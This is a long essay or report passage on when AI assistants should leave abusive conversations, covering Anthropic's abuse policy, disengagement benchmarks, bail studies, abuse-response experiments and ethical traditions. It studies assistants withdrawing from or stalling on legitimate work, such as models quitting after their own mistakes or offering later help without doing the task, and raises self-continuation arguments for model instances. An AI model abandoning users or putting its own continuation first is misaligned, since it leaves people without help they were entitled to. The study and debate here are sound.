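The abuse has to be both sustained and pointless. A researcher who sends a model hundreds of insults to see what happens meets only the first condition, and someone who swears at Claude once for breaking a program meets neither. About half of the hostile messages in Searchable's data followed a chatbot's mistake, so much of what angry users type probably doesn't meet both conditions.

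A user who starts with a real complaint and is still berating Claude an hour later is harder to classify. Kimmins notes that Anthropic has not made clear how it will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty. A transcript often doesn't show why someone wrote what they did, and a user can always claim afterwards to have been testing the model.

Press reports disagreed about the penalty. According to Kimmins's headline, Anthropic is banning users, but Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the wording doesn't mention bans. Anthropic could still ban users under a general clause that lets it warn, throttle, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking any part of the policy. EconoTimes reports that the primary response on Claude.ai and Claude Code will still be for Claude to end the conversation. The general clause may matter more for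 people who reach Claude through another company's product.

### Whether there is anything to protect

The announcement drew ridicule. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a debate about whether to treat software like a person. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a malfunctioning toaster. If that comparison is right, the rule protects nobody, and when Claude ends a conversation, a product has simply stopped working.

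Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made a more careful version of the objection. According to Goa, he holds that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer", and that consciousness is very probably a biological property that software can't reproduce. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and Claude then behaves as though the uncertainty were real.

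Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude suffers, and describes itself as very unsure whether language models, Claude included, have any moral status. Before releasing the tool, it tested Claude Opus 4 and found a consistent aversion to harm, something resembling distress when users steered conversations toward abuse, and a tendency to end such conversations when able to. In 2025 Kyle Fish, the company's first AI welfare researcher, who co-wrote the bail study, put the chance that Claude or another current model was conscious at about 15%. Earlier internal estimates for one model had ranged from 0.15% to 15%. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, estimated a 15% to 20% chance that it was conscious.

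Suleyman's charge of circularity applies strongly to that last number, since a model's estimate of its own consciousness depends heavily on what its developer trained it to say. It applies less to Fish's estimate, which is a person's judgement and doesn't have to rest on Claude's self-description. But none of these figures is a measurement. The behaviour in Anthropic's tests can't settle whether Claude is conscious either, because a system trained on human writing would probably produce the language of distress whether or not it felt anything.

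The case for letting Claude end abusive conversations doesn't require a high probability that abuse can harm Claude. If Claude ends conversations only in rare and extreme cases, and the user can start another at once, a mistake does very little harm. The same reasoning would not support a more harmful concession, such as letting Claude drop a user who needed it, and Anthropic's exception for people at risk is consistent with that limit.

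Suleyman also fears that a powerful system may be impossible to control if it believes it has rights. This objection is to what Anthropic teaches Claude about itself, and a company could let its model end an abusive chat without teaching it the same things.

Goa also quotes Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm, who prefers to set aside the question of consciousness. He says these systems reflect what people put into them, at scale, and that this is reason enough for the rule. His argument supports a ban only if abuse makes the models worse. EconoTimes explains that Claude's optional memory can carry context between chats and that Anthropic trains on some conversations, but that neither fact shows that an insult permanently changes a deployed model.

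The document in Suleyman's complaint is Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from the model. Anthropic writes there that it wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries in cases of insult, malice or sustained abuse. Setting a boundary is a milder response than leaving. Goa notes that the constitution also uses the phrase "conscientious objector" for how Claude should handle requests it finds ethically wrong. Such an objector declines the request but need not end the conversation.

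### Eight models under sustained abuse

Published rules describe only what developers intend. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models responded in July 2026 when a user with a harmless request became steadily more abusive. In each five-turn conversation, the user began with a neutral request, grew frustrated, then insulting, then personally abusive, and finally kept up the abuse. The requests involved coding, facts, planning or writing. Each model went through eight scripts, three times in English and three times in Chinese, for a total of 48 conversations.

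Guey and colleagues defined *hard disengagement* as an explicit, unconditional statement that the assistant will not continue, with no option to resume the task now, later or in another thread. An offer to continue if the insults stop does not count as hard disengagement. *Soft withdrawal* is any other observable step back, such as pausing, or stopping while inviting the user to return. They also recorded whether each reply offered further help, did any work on a task, or set a boundary by responding to the user's tone.

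The table shows the share of final replies after sustained abuse that had each feature. A reply can count in several columns, but never as both hard and soft.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Sets a boundary | Offers further help | Contains task work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
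| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 79.2% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. When Guey and colleagues shuffled the model labels 100,000 times among matching conversations, no shuffle produced hard-disengagement rates that varied as much. The individual rates are less certain because each comes from only 48 conversations. A model that never disengaged in those conversations might still do so up to about 7% of the time.

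OpenAI's two models responded to abuse very differently. GPT-5.5 usually objected to the user's tone and kept working, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended nearly a third of the conversations unconditionally.

Both Claude models always offered further help in their final replies, but they were among the least likely to do any work in them. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 of its final replies and included task-related work in only seven. A user who needs code fixed tonight is still left without help if the assistant only offers to help later. Grok 4.5 did some work in 44 of its 48 replies and also objected to the abuse in most of them, so an assistant can object and keep working in the same reply.

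Gemini ended half its conversations without mentioning how the user had behaved. A typical reply was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." The word "Understood" suggests that the model may sometimes have been complying with a user who told it to go away, rather than withdrawing because of insults. The reply also gives the user no reason for the departure and no behavior to correct.

The eight models disengaged only after abuse had built up. None of their replies to the first three turns showed hard disengagement, but 4 of 384 replies did at the fourth turn and 62 of 384 did at the fifth. The fifth-turn rates were nearly the same in English (15.6%) and Chinese (16.7%).

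In a smaller comparison, only 1 of 64 conversations ended in hard disengagement when users stayed frustrated for all five turns without making personal insults, compared with 11 of 96 abusive conversations on the same tasks. The two sets of messages also differed in wording and repetition, so the comparison can't show that the insults caused the difference, but it suggests that these models rarely disengage when users are only frustrated.

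Models also didn't always stick to an announcement that the conversation was over. In four conversations, a model disengaged at the fourth turn and the researchers sent the fifth message anyway. The model refused unconditionally again in only one of them. The study covers what models write, not whether an app then closes the chat. Claude's tool does close the conversation, but the user can start another, and a message telling the user this would count as soft withdrawal under these definitions.

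The figures for soft withdrawal are less reliable than those for hard disengagement. Three other AI models labelled every reply by majority vote, and human coders then checked a large sample. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the AI labels scored 0.84 against the human ones for hard disengagement but only 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The AI judges also saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they may have missed work that made sense only given earlier turns. The models being tested ran without any instructions from the researchers, whereas companies that build products on them usually add their own.

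An assistant might also withdraw less visibly, by doing worse work. Guey and colleagues did not measure the quality of answers. EconoTimes describes two studies that varied the tone of a single prompt, with conflicting results. In 2024 Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. In 2025 Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two answers on their 50-question test. Both studies are too old and too small to show how a current model performs after an hour of insults.

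### Models that can leave for any reason

Ensign and colleagues asked a broader question. They gave models a way out and observed which conversations they left, abusive or not. They call leaving in this way a *bail*, and they offered it by three methods:

- *Bail tool.* The model can call a tool that ends the conversation.
- *Bail string.* The model can end the conversation by writing a particular phrase.
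- *Bail prompt.* After a reply, the researchers insert a temporary message asking the model whether it wants to leave.

Researchers took two large collections of real conversations between people and earlier chatbots and had three models respond to each user message in turn. The share of conversations in which a model bailed at least once ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

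Those rates are probably too high. The models were continuing conversations that contained another chatbot's replies, and a separate test suggested that this alone could make bail rates up to four times higher. Ensign and colleagues could not fully explain the effect. They also estimated that the bail prompt had a false positive rate of 22%, and found that the order in which it listed staying and leaving affected the answer. After correcting for the false positives and a fourfold inflation, they estimate that models would bail from 0.06% to 7% of real conversations. Because four times was the largest inflation they found, the true rates for some models may be higher.

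A range that wide reflects the methods more than any settled wish to leave. If a model stays when it has a tool for leaving but leaves when someone asks whether it would like to, the question is partly causing it to leave. A developer that wanted its assistant to leave rarely could achieve this partly by choosing how to offer the option.

Models can bail without refusing the user's request, so bailing is not just a strong form of refusing. By the researchers' approximation, this happened in up to 13% of the real conversations. The researchers also wrote a set of test prompts in 163 categories and ran it on many more models. A model's refusal rate on these prompts did not seem to predict how often it bailed. The median bail rates were 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with downloadable weights. Each test was a single message, so the set could not include a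 user who keeps up the abuse.

To see why models left, the researchers examined 8,319 conversations that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had left. Abusive users were one category among many, along with harmful requests, disgusting material, role-play, and users who insisted on playing the assistant themselves. Many of the conversations that models left were sexual, and 728, probably all from one person, were about fish that died from farts.

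The three models that continued the real conversations are now old, and two of them were very small even by 2025 standards. Guey and colleagues tested much newer models but gave them no way to end the conversation. So neither study shows how often a current model would leave a persistently abusive user if it could.

Some of the models' departures had nothing to do with bad behaviour by users. Qwen sometimes made a mistake, accepted the user's correction and then left without giving the right answer, apparently because it had lost confidence in its ability to give accurate information. A current assistant with the same habit would abandon many people when they had most reason to be annoyed with it. Anyone who later treated its departures as a record of abuse would be blaming those users for the assistant's mistakes.

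## How withdrawal affects the person left behind

Buddhist stories support opposite beliefs about what withdrawal does to people. The brahmin who cursed the Buddha changed his attitude because the Buddha kept talking to him, while Channa changed his after the other monks stopped talking to him. Channa also fainted when he heard the penalty, so being left may hurt even a person it helps. Stories can't show how often either outcome occurs, but experiments with chatbots and robots might, because researchers can give hundreds of people the same response and count how many react in each way.

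### Talking to people who post insults

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation reforms hostile people. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they invited about 7,400 people who had posted a comment that was removed and that a classifier rated as toxic. 893 agreed to take part, unpaid. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that received no chatbot messages. The rest received messages from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chatbots instructed to help them think about how they behaved online. In the 553 conversations that followed, each side typically sent three messages.

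Participants trolled or were hostile in 21% of the conversations. They swore at the bot, dismissed it or tried to make it break its rules. The bots stayed calm, which sometimes improved the conversation, but many of these people got bored and left. One participant explained a removed comment by insulting the other person's nationality, then accepted the bot's offer of advice with "Sure!!!"

The experiment ran in two waves. In the first, from August to December 2023, the bots opened by asking why the participant had written the removed comment. Many participants became defensive or found the bots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them open with a broader question, either about what makes an online conversation productive or about something the participant had done online and wasn't proud of. Hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11% of the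 total, and those in which participants reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%.

The gentler opening may explain much of that, but the invitation changed too. The first invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of people accepted it, while only 9% accepted the vaguer second one. Some people who would have sworn at the bot in the first wave may have ignored the second invitation.

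Foote and colleagues then looked at what participants posted over four weeks. They measured how toxic the comments were, what proportion were toxic, whether moderators removed any more of them and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. Participants didn't differ significantly from the control group on any of these measures. People who had reflective conversations didn't improve more than people who had hostile ones.

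Participants may have told the bots what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Many also already knew that they had behaved badly, so they didn't need another reminder. People who had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to have hostile conversations, which suggests that the pleasant conversations were mostly with people who rarely offended and had little room to improve.

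This is fairly good evidence against expecting one patient conversation to reform anybody, at least with the chatbots of 2023, which were much weaker than current ones. It is only weak evidence about whether months of contact could change a neo-Nazi's views, as Bhardwaj thought they might. The study also didn't compare staying with leaving, since the participants had insulted other people rather than the bot, and nobody broke off contact with the control group.

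### What to say to an abusive user

Studies of voice assistants from about 2019 to 2020 come closer to the case of an assistant facing abuse. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to rate existing systems' replies to abuse. Polite refusal scored well throughout, while ratings of some other replies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. These ratings show what onlookers consider appropriate, which may not be what makes an abuser stop.

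In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured how abusers behaved. Between May and August 2020, their chatbot talked to ordinary owners of Amazon's Alexa devices, who didn't have to give their names. When a user made an offensive remark, and these were mostly sexual, the bot chose one way of responding and used it throughout the conversation. The researchers counted how many conversations contained another offensive remark.

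| The bot's response | Conversations | Share with another offensive remark |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why the user said that | 1,755 | 95.2% |
| Politely avoids the topic, using the user's name | 867 | 93.8% |
| Politely avoids the topic | 1,724 | 91.8% |
| Objects, then changes the subject | 1,859 | 47.1% |
| Avoids the topic, then changes the subject | 1,759 | 46.6% |
| Sympathises, then changes the subject | 1,814 | 43.2% |
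| Avoids the topic, using the user's name, then changes the subject | 860 | 40.6% |

Changing the subject made by far the largest difference. When the reply was only "I'd rather not talk about that", most users repeated themselves straight away. Adding a question about their favourite musician gave them something else to answer, and about half never went back to the abuse in that conversation. The researchers had hoped that asking users why they had been offensive would make them reflect, but it mostly led them to do it again.

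The smaller differences are less certain. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an earlier report on an Alexa chatbot, concluded that using the person's name with plain avoidance made further abuse less likely. In the larger experiment, the name helped only when the bot also changed the subject. Sympathy had a slight advantage over avoidance, though the bot expressed it by saying that it would talk about the topic if it could, which is an odd reply to an obscene remark.

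Objecting worked about as well as avoiding the topic when the bot also changed the subject. Objecting therefore probably doesn't provoke more abuse, though the bot never objected without changing the subject. Li and colleagues also had a reason to prefer objecting. Alexa's default voice was female, and they worried that users who weren't criticized for their remarks would expect women to put up with the same treatment.

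The bot never left a conversation. The competition's rules required the researchers to keep customers satisfied, which stopped them from testing "love-withdrawal", a strategy borrowed from studies of how parents discipline children. Their measure couldn't have tested leaving anyway, because once an assistant ends a conversation, the rate of further abuse in it is zero, whether the user is sorry or has opened a new chat to continue. A proper test would randomly assign abusive users to an assistant that leaves or one that objects and keeps working, then follow them into later conversations, as Foote and colleagues followed their participants for weeks.

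No study described here shows that an AI assistant reduces later abuse by leaving a conversation. Guey and colleagues measured how often assistants leave, but their users were scripts that couldn't learn.

### Robots that hide or run away

The best evidence that withdrawal can reduce abuse comes from a robot tortoise called Shelly. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* reports that South Korean researchers built it for groups of five to seven children, who sometimes hit or kicked it. When they did, Shelly pulled its head and limbs into its shell and stopped playing. Hiding for 14 seconds significantly reduced the abuse compared with not hiding. Hiding for 7 seconds increased it, because the children enjoyed making the robot hide. When Shelly hid for 28 seconds, they got bored and wandered off.

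Leaving can therefore reward the person who causes it. An adult trying to get a reaction from a chatbot may count a closed conversation as a success, much as the children did when Shelly hid briefly.

Shelly's success also depended on conditions that most assistants lack. The researchers told the children beforehand that the robot would get scared and hide if they hurt it, so when it hid, the children knew why and knew it would come back. The other children, who wanted to keep playing, complained to whoever had hit it. The Kosambi monks settled their quarrel under similar pressure, after laypeople stopped giving them alms. A person alone with a chatbot faces no such pressure. Jason Choi, one of Shelly's designers, told the magazine that his team hadn't checked whether the children became gentler with other robots.

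Choi also said that, in earlier research, robots that gave verbal warnings or ran away tended to excite children and encourage more abuse. Running away can still work if the robot does it early enough. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* describes a robot in a shopping mall that used a statistical model to predict abuse and escape before it began, which reduced the number of incidents. The children had fewer opportunities to misbehave, but the result doesn't suggest that they learned to behave better.

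### The harm of being refused or cut off

People can feel rejected by machines. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on how robots treat members of a group, cites a study in which participants felt excluded when a robot told them it did not want to interact with them again. That is close to hard disengagement. The paper adds that people are quick to detect ostracism, even where there is none, and that years of it can lead to helplessness and depression. Those long-term effects come from research on exclusion by other people, and a single rejection by a robot is much less serious.

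Most research on chatbots concerns refusals, usually of people who have done nothing abusive. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt shame when the chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. Another was angry and sad, and said it was like "losing a friend". He later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help, and mentioned that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

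The survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the effect over the first few hours and 4.07 over days or longer, so they expected a refusal to do slight harm at first and then make little difference. But these were opinions about examples taken mostly from complaints on Reddit and in the news. Only 13 of the users had been refused themselves while looking for this kind of support, and nobody measured their health afterwards.

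In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when its safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They compare this to a therapist abandoning a client by stopping treatment without preparing them. The analogy is reasonable, and they illustrate it with a user's social media post, but they present the harm as a concept for others to test and don't claim to have measured it.

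They propose that a chatbot should end such a conversation in stages. It explains its limits before any crisis. When a limit applies, it acknowledges the person's feelings, names the rule in plain language, offers at least two safe options and helps the person carry out the one they choose. It also tells them that the limit comes from its design and isn't their fault. An assistant leaving because of abuse couldn't honestly tell the user that they weren't at fault. It would have to name the behaviour, which may cause some shame, or give up any chance that the user learns from its departure.

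In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a chatbot's replies over 18 exchanges. Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. People were also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The chatbot refused because it lacked information, so these results may not apply to a user who has just been told off for insults.

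Repeating a refusal seems to make things worse, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play users who had done something wrong and wouldn't take responsibility, in 2,980 conversations with five chatbots. Some of the chatbots repeated a refusal word for word. For example, a user asks why he should care about a theft when the shop has insurance, and the chatbot tells him twice that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. Deng and colleagues call the result an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or stops interacting.

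The study measured how often conversations broke down in some way. With GPT-4o, the best of the five chatbots, 64% did when the simulated user had only a personality to follow, and 77% did when it also had instructions to grow steadily more hostile. But those instructions told the simulated user to get angry midway and sound tired or detached by the end, whatever the chatbot said. The study therefore shows that the chatbots handled escalation badly, but it can't show that repeated refusals caused the escalation or that they would harm a real person.

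### When a suicidal user declines help

Ignored advice is most worrying when the listener's life is at risk. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

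Every chatbot initially recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of ten possible refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five pairs of consecutive versions tested, the newer version stopped sooner. When the user expressed an intention to act on suicidal thoughts, the chatbots continued for only 1.26 more refusals than when the user passively wished to be dead.

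Most of the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help still offered to keep talking. They dropped only that advice, much as Confucius told Zigong to do with a friend who won't listen. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually recommended outside help again after the subject had changed, but almost never asked about safety. Counting only recommendations would make Gemini look much more attentive than it was.

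Staying in this way has its own risk. The chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A person who has just said they would rather talk to the chatbot than to anyone else may take this offer of support as a reason not to call anyone. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people respond this way or how many times a chatbot should suggest outside help.

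It does show that the chatbots hardly ever tried a different approach. Training for people who may meet someone in a suicidal crisis teaches them to find out what is stopping the person from getting help and to help address it. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173, or 2%, asked about such obstacles. Someone who won't call a crisis line for fear that the police will come needs a different answer from someone who thinks they aren't ill enough to deserve help, and a chatbot can't tell the two apart without asking.

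## When an assistant should disengage under each tradition's tests

Ministers, monks and rabbis devised their tests for people who get tired, remember past arguments and could spend their time on something else. An AI assistant differs from such people in ways that weaken some of the four grounds for leaving (futility, insult, complicity and the good of the person being left) more than others.

### What does not carry over

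An assistant may lose nothing by staying. This mainly weakens insult as a reason to leave, since contempt may not hurt the assistant. An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle argues that Buddhist ethics traditionally concerns beings that can suffer, so AIs are not morally relevant in their own right. Futility is a weaker reason too, because leaving one ruler frees a minister to advise another, while an assistant can talk to both at once.

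Leaving might harm an assistant, however. In *Claude's Right to Die*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) distinguish a model from its *instances*, each of which typically lasts for a single conversation. Instances of the same model don't share information as they run, and they can compete with one another or behave quite differently. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that if anything in the system has a welfare, it is probably the instance, and that an instance that closes its conversation more or less ends its own life without understanding the choice. They acknowledge that the argument applies equally to users who close a chat. The argument fails if nothing in the system has a welfare, but if abuse can hurt an assistant, leaving may hurt it more. The Stoics compared life to a party, but they required a better reason than rudeness for ending one's life.

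Searchable's figures suggest that the assistant has often caused the user's anger. Anger at a real failure is poor evidence of contempt, which weakens the case for leaving over an insult. A correct answer may also end the anger, which weakens the case for leaving because the conversation is hopeless.

Mencius thought that a minister who took office because the ruler treated him courteously could leave when the courtesy stopped. An assistant didn't choose its role or bargain for good treatment. Its developer offered a service to the user, who may be paying for it. This is another reason to give insult less weight as a ground for leaving. It also weakens the case for leaving for the user's own good, because someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed hasn't asked for moral training. Complicity is still just as strong a reason to leave, since helping with a fraud is wrong whoever assigned the work.

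Many assistants remember little or nothing from earlier conversations. An assistant without those memories can't tell whether it is objecting for the first time or the tenth, so it has little basis for deciding that objecting again would be futile.

The user can also usually open a new chat. According to Anthropic, after Claude ends a conversation, the user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. A user who can return within seconds is unlikely to learn much from the departure, which weakens the case for leaving for the user's own good. Avoiding complicity also becomes a weaker reason to leave, though not to refuse, because leaving prevents nothing if the user gets the help in the next chat.

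### If patience costs nothing

These differences support a serious objection to letting assistants leave at all. People need to limit their patience because their time, energy and self-respect are limited. If an assistant loses none of these by staying, its patience should have no limit, and leaving would copy a human weakness.

The philosopher Nicolas Bommarito might not call the assistant patient, since he holds that patience requires "some suffering or frustration". Miller and Furr (2025), in *Patience*, disagree, and define patience roughly as reacting with a reasonable level of calmness when progress towards a goal is slower than one would like. The person must believe they can reach the goal, and staying calm for too long is a vice. Miller and Furr leave open whether someone can be virtuously patient in pursuing a bad goal, as a patient assassin does. They were describing people, but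 their account suggests that the goal, and not only the strain, can be a reason to stop being patient. An assistant that never tires still shows bad judgement if it keeps working towards an impossible or harmful goal.

Several reasons for leaving don't depend on whether the assistant suffers. Helping someone do harm is complicity even if the helper doesn't suffer. More talk can also make the other person worse, which is why Aquinas thought fraternal correction should sometimes be given up.

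The user's habits may suffer as well. Love of All Wisdom's *Should we be polite to AIs* (2026) draws on Aristotle's view that actions form habits and Confucius's view that etiquette is central to virtue. It concludes that being rude to a machine builds bad habits, whatever the machine feels. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that an assistant's engagement should depend on how the user behaves. It warns that people who can abuse an assistant without consequences may come to expect the same lack of boundaries from other people. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly suggests that people used to an assistant's "infinite patience" may judge human carers more harshly.

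The argument from habits has two weaknesses. Lange and colleagues offer a moral rationale for graded responses but call for experiments on when to use them, so the spillover is not established. And if the aim is to show users that abuse has consequences, a verbal objection might do that without the assistant leaving.

Futility alone also gives a tireless speaker little reason to stop. In the earlier example of the minister, the chance that another speech would work fell to about 0.6% after ten failures. Someone who can speak without effort might as well take that chance, unless repetition wastes the listener's time or makes them more resistant.

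The reply fails completely for an adult who is cruel to a chatbot in private but treats people well and harms nobody. If the chatbot has no welfare, it has no positive reason to leave such a person. Leaving can be defended only on the ground that it, too, does little harm.

### Robots that rebuke

Philosophers have applied Confucian ethics to machines, chiefly to ask when a robot should speak up. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that a robot should rebuke people who make unethical requests, even if this is impolite. They rely partly on their own preliminary experiments, in which people imagined or watched someone ordering a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two computers, and the robot asking which one. Afterwards, the destruction seemed more acceptable to participants, and they thought it seemed more acceptable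 to the robot too. So a robot that only asks a practical question can seem to approve of a request, as can an adviser who says nothing.

Zhu and colleagues use two conditions that the seventeenth-century Confucian Wang Fuzhi set for a rebuke. It should be timely, which for a robot means objecting when someone asks for help with a wrong, before it is done. The speaker should also expect the rebuke to help the person reflect, which is a futility test. They also quote the philosopher Liu's principle that a robot must refuse to help with projects that would bring out a person's evil qualities. Because Confucian care weakens as relationships become more distant, they think a robot owes more to its regular teammates than to strangers. By that reasoning, a public chatbot has a fairly weak duty to improve its users, though it can still refuse to help them do harm.

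In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder examines the role of shame in this proposal. Zhu and colleagues expect a rebuke to work because the person feels ashamed before a trusted companion, but Elder cites evidence from teaching that fits poorly with this. Students often take a teacher's criticism of a draft as a personal attack and change little, but they rewrite much more when they believe the comments come from an automated reader. Language learners paired with a robot tutor made more mistakes at first and improved more later, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. Neither example concerns moral learning, but if people accept a machine's criticism partly because it doesn't seem to judge them, an assistant that acts wounded or indignant loses that advantage.

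Other writers have asked which categories suit machines. Gunkel (2020), in *Shifting Perspectives*, welcomed the Confucian approach because much of robot ethics gets stuck on whether a machine qualifies as a moral agent. In Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites*, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim proposes giving robots role obligations, which he calls "rites", instead of rights. Tabaczek (2024), who starts from Aquinas, allows that present kinds of AI might have some kind of virtue, but questions whether categories based on human dispositions fit them.

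Role obligations are hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because, as Lange and colleagues observe, it usually has no clearly defined role. It may act as a clerk, a tutor and a confidant for the same person in one afternoon. The tests therefore have to start from what each user asks for.

### Angry users and cruel ones

Suppose a user starts swearing after an assistant has broken the same program three times. Under nearly every tradition, the assistant should keep working. If it examined itself as Mencius advises, it would find its own fault at the first step, and Epictetus would tell it to blame itself before blaming the user. If it has been dodging the question, it also fails the Buddha's test of who is fit to talk with, and the failure is its own rather than the user's. Xunzi might refuse to argue with someone so contentious, but an assistant can fix a program without arguing.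 Shmuel ruled that a curse ends the duty to rebuke, but this doesn't justify leaving, because the user has done little to deserve a rebuke.

In practice the user will often leave first. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of people's messages to ChatGPT, expressions of frustration such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a user would stop engaging. An assistant should therefore treat swearing as a warning about its own work. Code that Anthropic accidentally leaked in March 2026 appears to scan what users type into Claude Code for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. But detecting a swear word is easier than telling whether it is abuse, since the user may be cursing a loop in their own code. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026)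 points out that content classifiers measure whether language is toxic, not whether the user is aiming it at the assistant.

If the assistant still can't fix the program, it should admit this and suggest another tool or person. Mencius said that an official who can't do his job resigns, and the assistant would be withdrawing for that reason, not because of the swearing.

The traditions disagree more about a user who spends two hours telling an assistant it is worthless, with no task in view. Mencius's gentleman eventually stops contending with such a person, but Mencius doesn't tell him to leave. A Stoic would deny that the insults did any harm. The Buddha kept talking to the brahmin who cursed him, but that man answered his question and proved willing to learn. The rabbis would release the assistant from any duty to rebuke the user, and Benedict would exclude the user after several warnings.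 None of them requires the assistant to keep listening indefinitely, and because there is no task, leaving deprives the user of no help.

An assistant that stays may also join in the abuse, a risk unrelated to suffering. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users started most of the harmful exchanges in its collection of conversations with companion chatbots. The chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages. Epictetus told students whose opinions weren't yet firm to avoid company that would shape them. An assistant that drifts towards its user's tone has a similar reason to disengage.

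The traditions also conflict over whether to tell the user why. Mencius's gentleman says nothing, while Leviticus requires the wronged person to speak. One plain sentence of explanation satisfies Leviticus and is unlikely to start an argument. Under the Buddhist rules, an offended monk can't overturn the bowl on his own. By the same reasoning, an assistant might end a chat, but people at the company should decide whether to suspend the account.

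### Users who do not listen

Suppose a polite user plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. She thanks the assistant for warning her and asks for help with the lease. The rule for ministers would require the assistant to resign after its third warning, but that would be absurd here, because the money is hers and the assistant isn't governing anybody on her behalf. Confucius's advice to Zigong fits much better, and under it the assistant should drop the subject and keep helping her.

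The rabbis disagree here. Rava would have the assistant object a hundred times, while Rabbi Abba would forbid advice that the user won't heed. Wang Fuzhi's condition that a rebuke should be likely to help suggests a compromise, in which the assistant would warn her clearly once and raise the matter again only if it had something new to tell her, such as that the lease would make her personally liable for the rent.

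Assistants may be more prone to giving in than to nagging. *JaleesBench* (2026), which scores assistants' advice against Islamic virtues, reports that weaker models "console readily and constrain reluctantly". They came closest to an acceptable standard on patience and failed worst on justice and some broader virtues.

Another polite user comes back every night to discuss the same quarrel with his sister and never calls her. Wang (2026), in *A Confucian Critique of AI (Perpetual) Friendship*, argues that a companion who is always available removes the solitude in which Confucians believe people examine themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companion apps let relationships end naturally and avoid personas that are always warm and never critical. These arguments support ending a conversation only for the user's own good, even though he is neither abusive nor hopeless.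 This reason is the easiest to misuse, and some people have nobody else to talk to, so the assistant should suggest stopping for the night and leave the decision to him.

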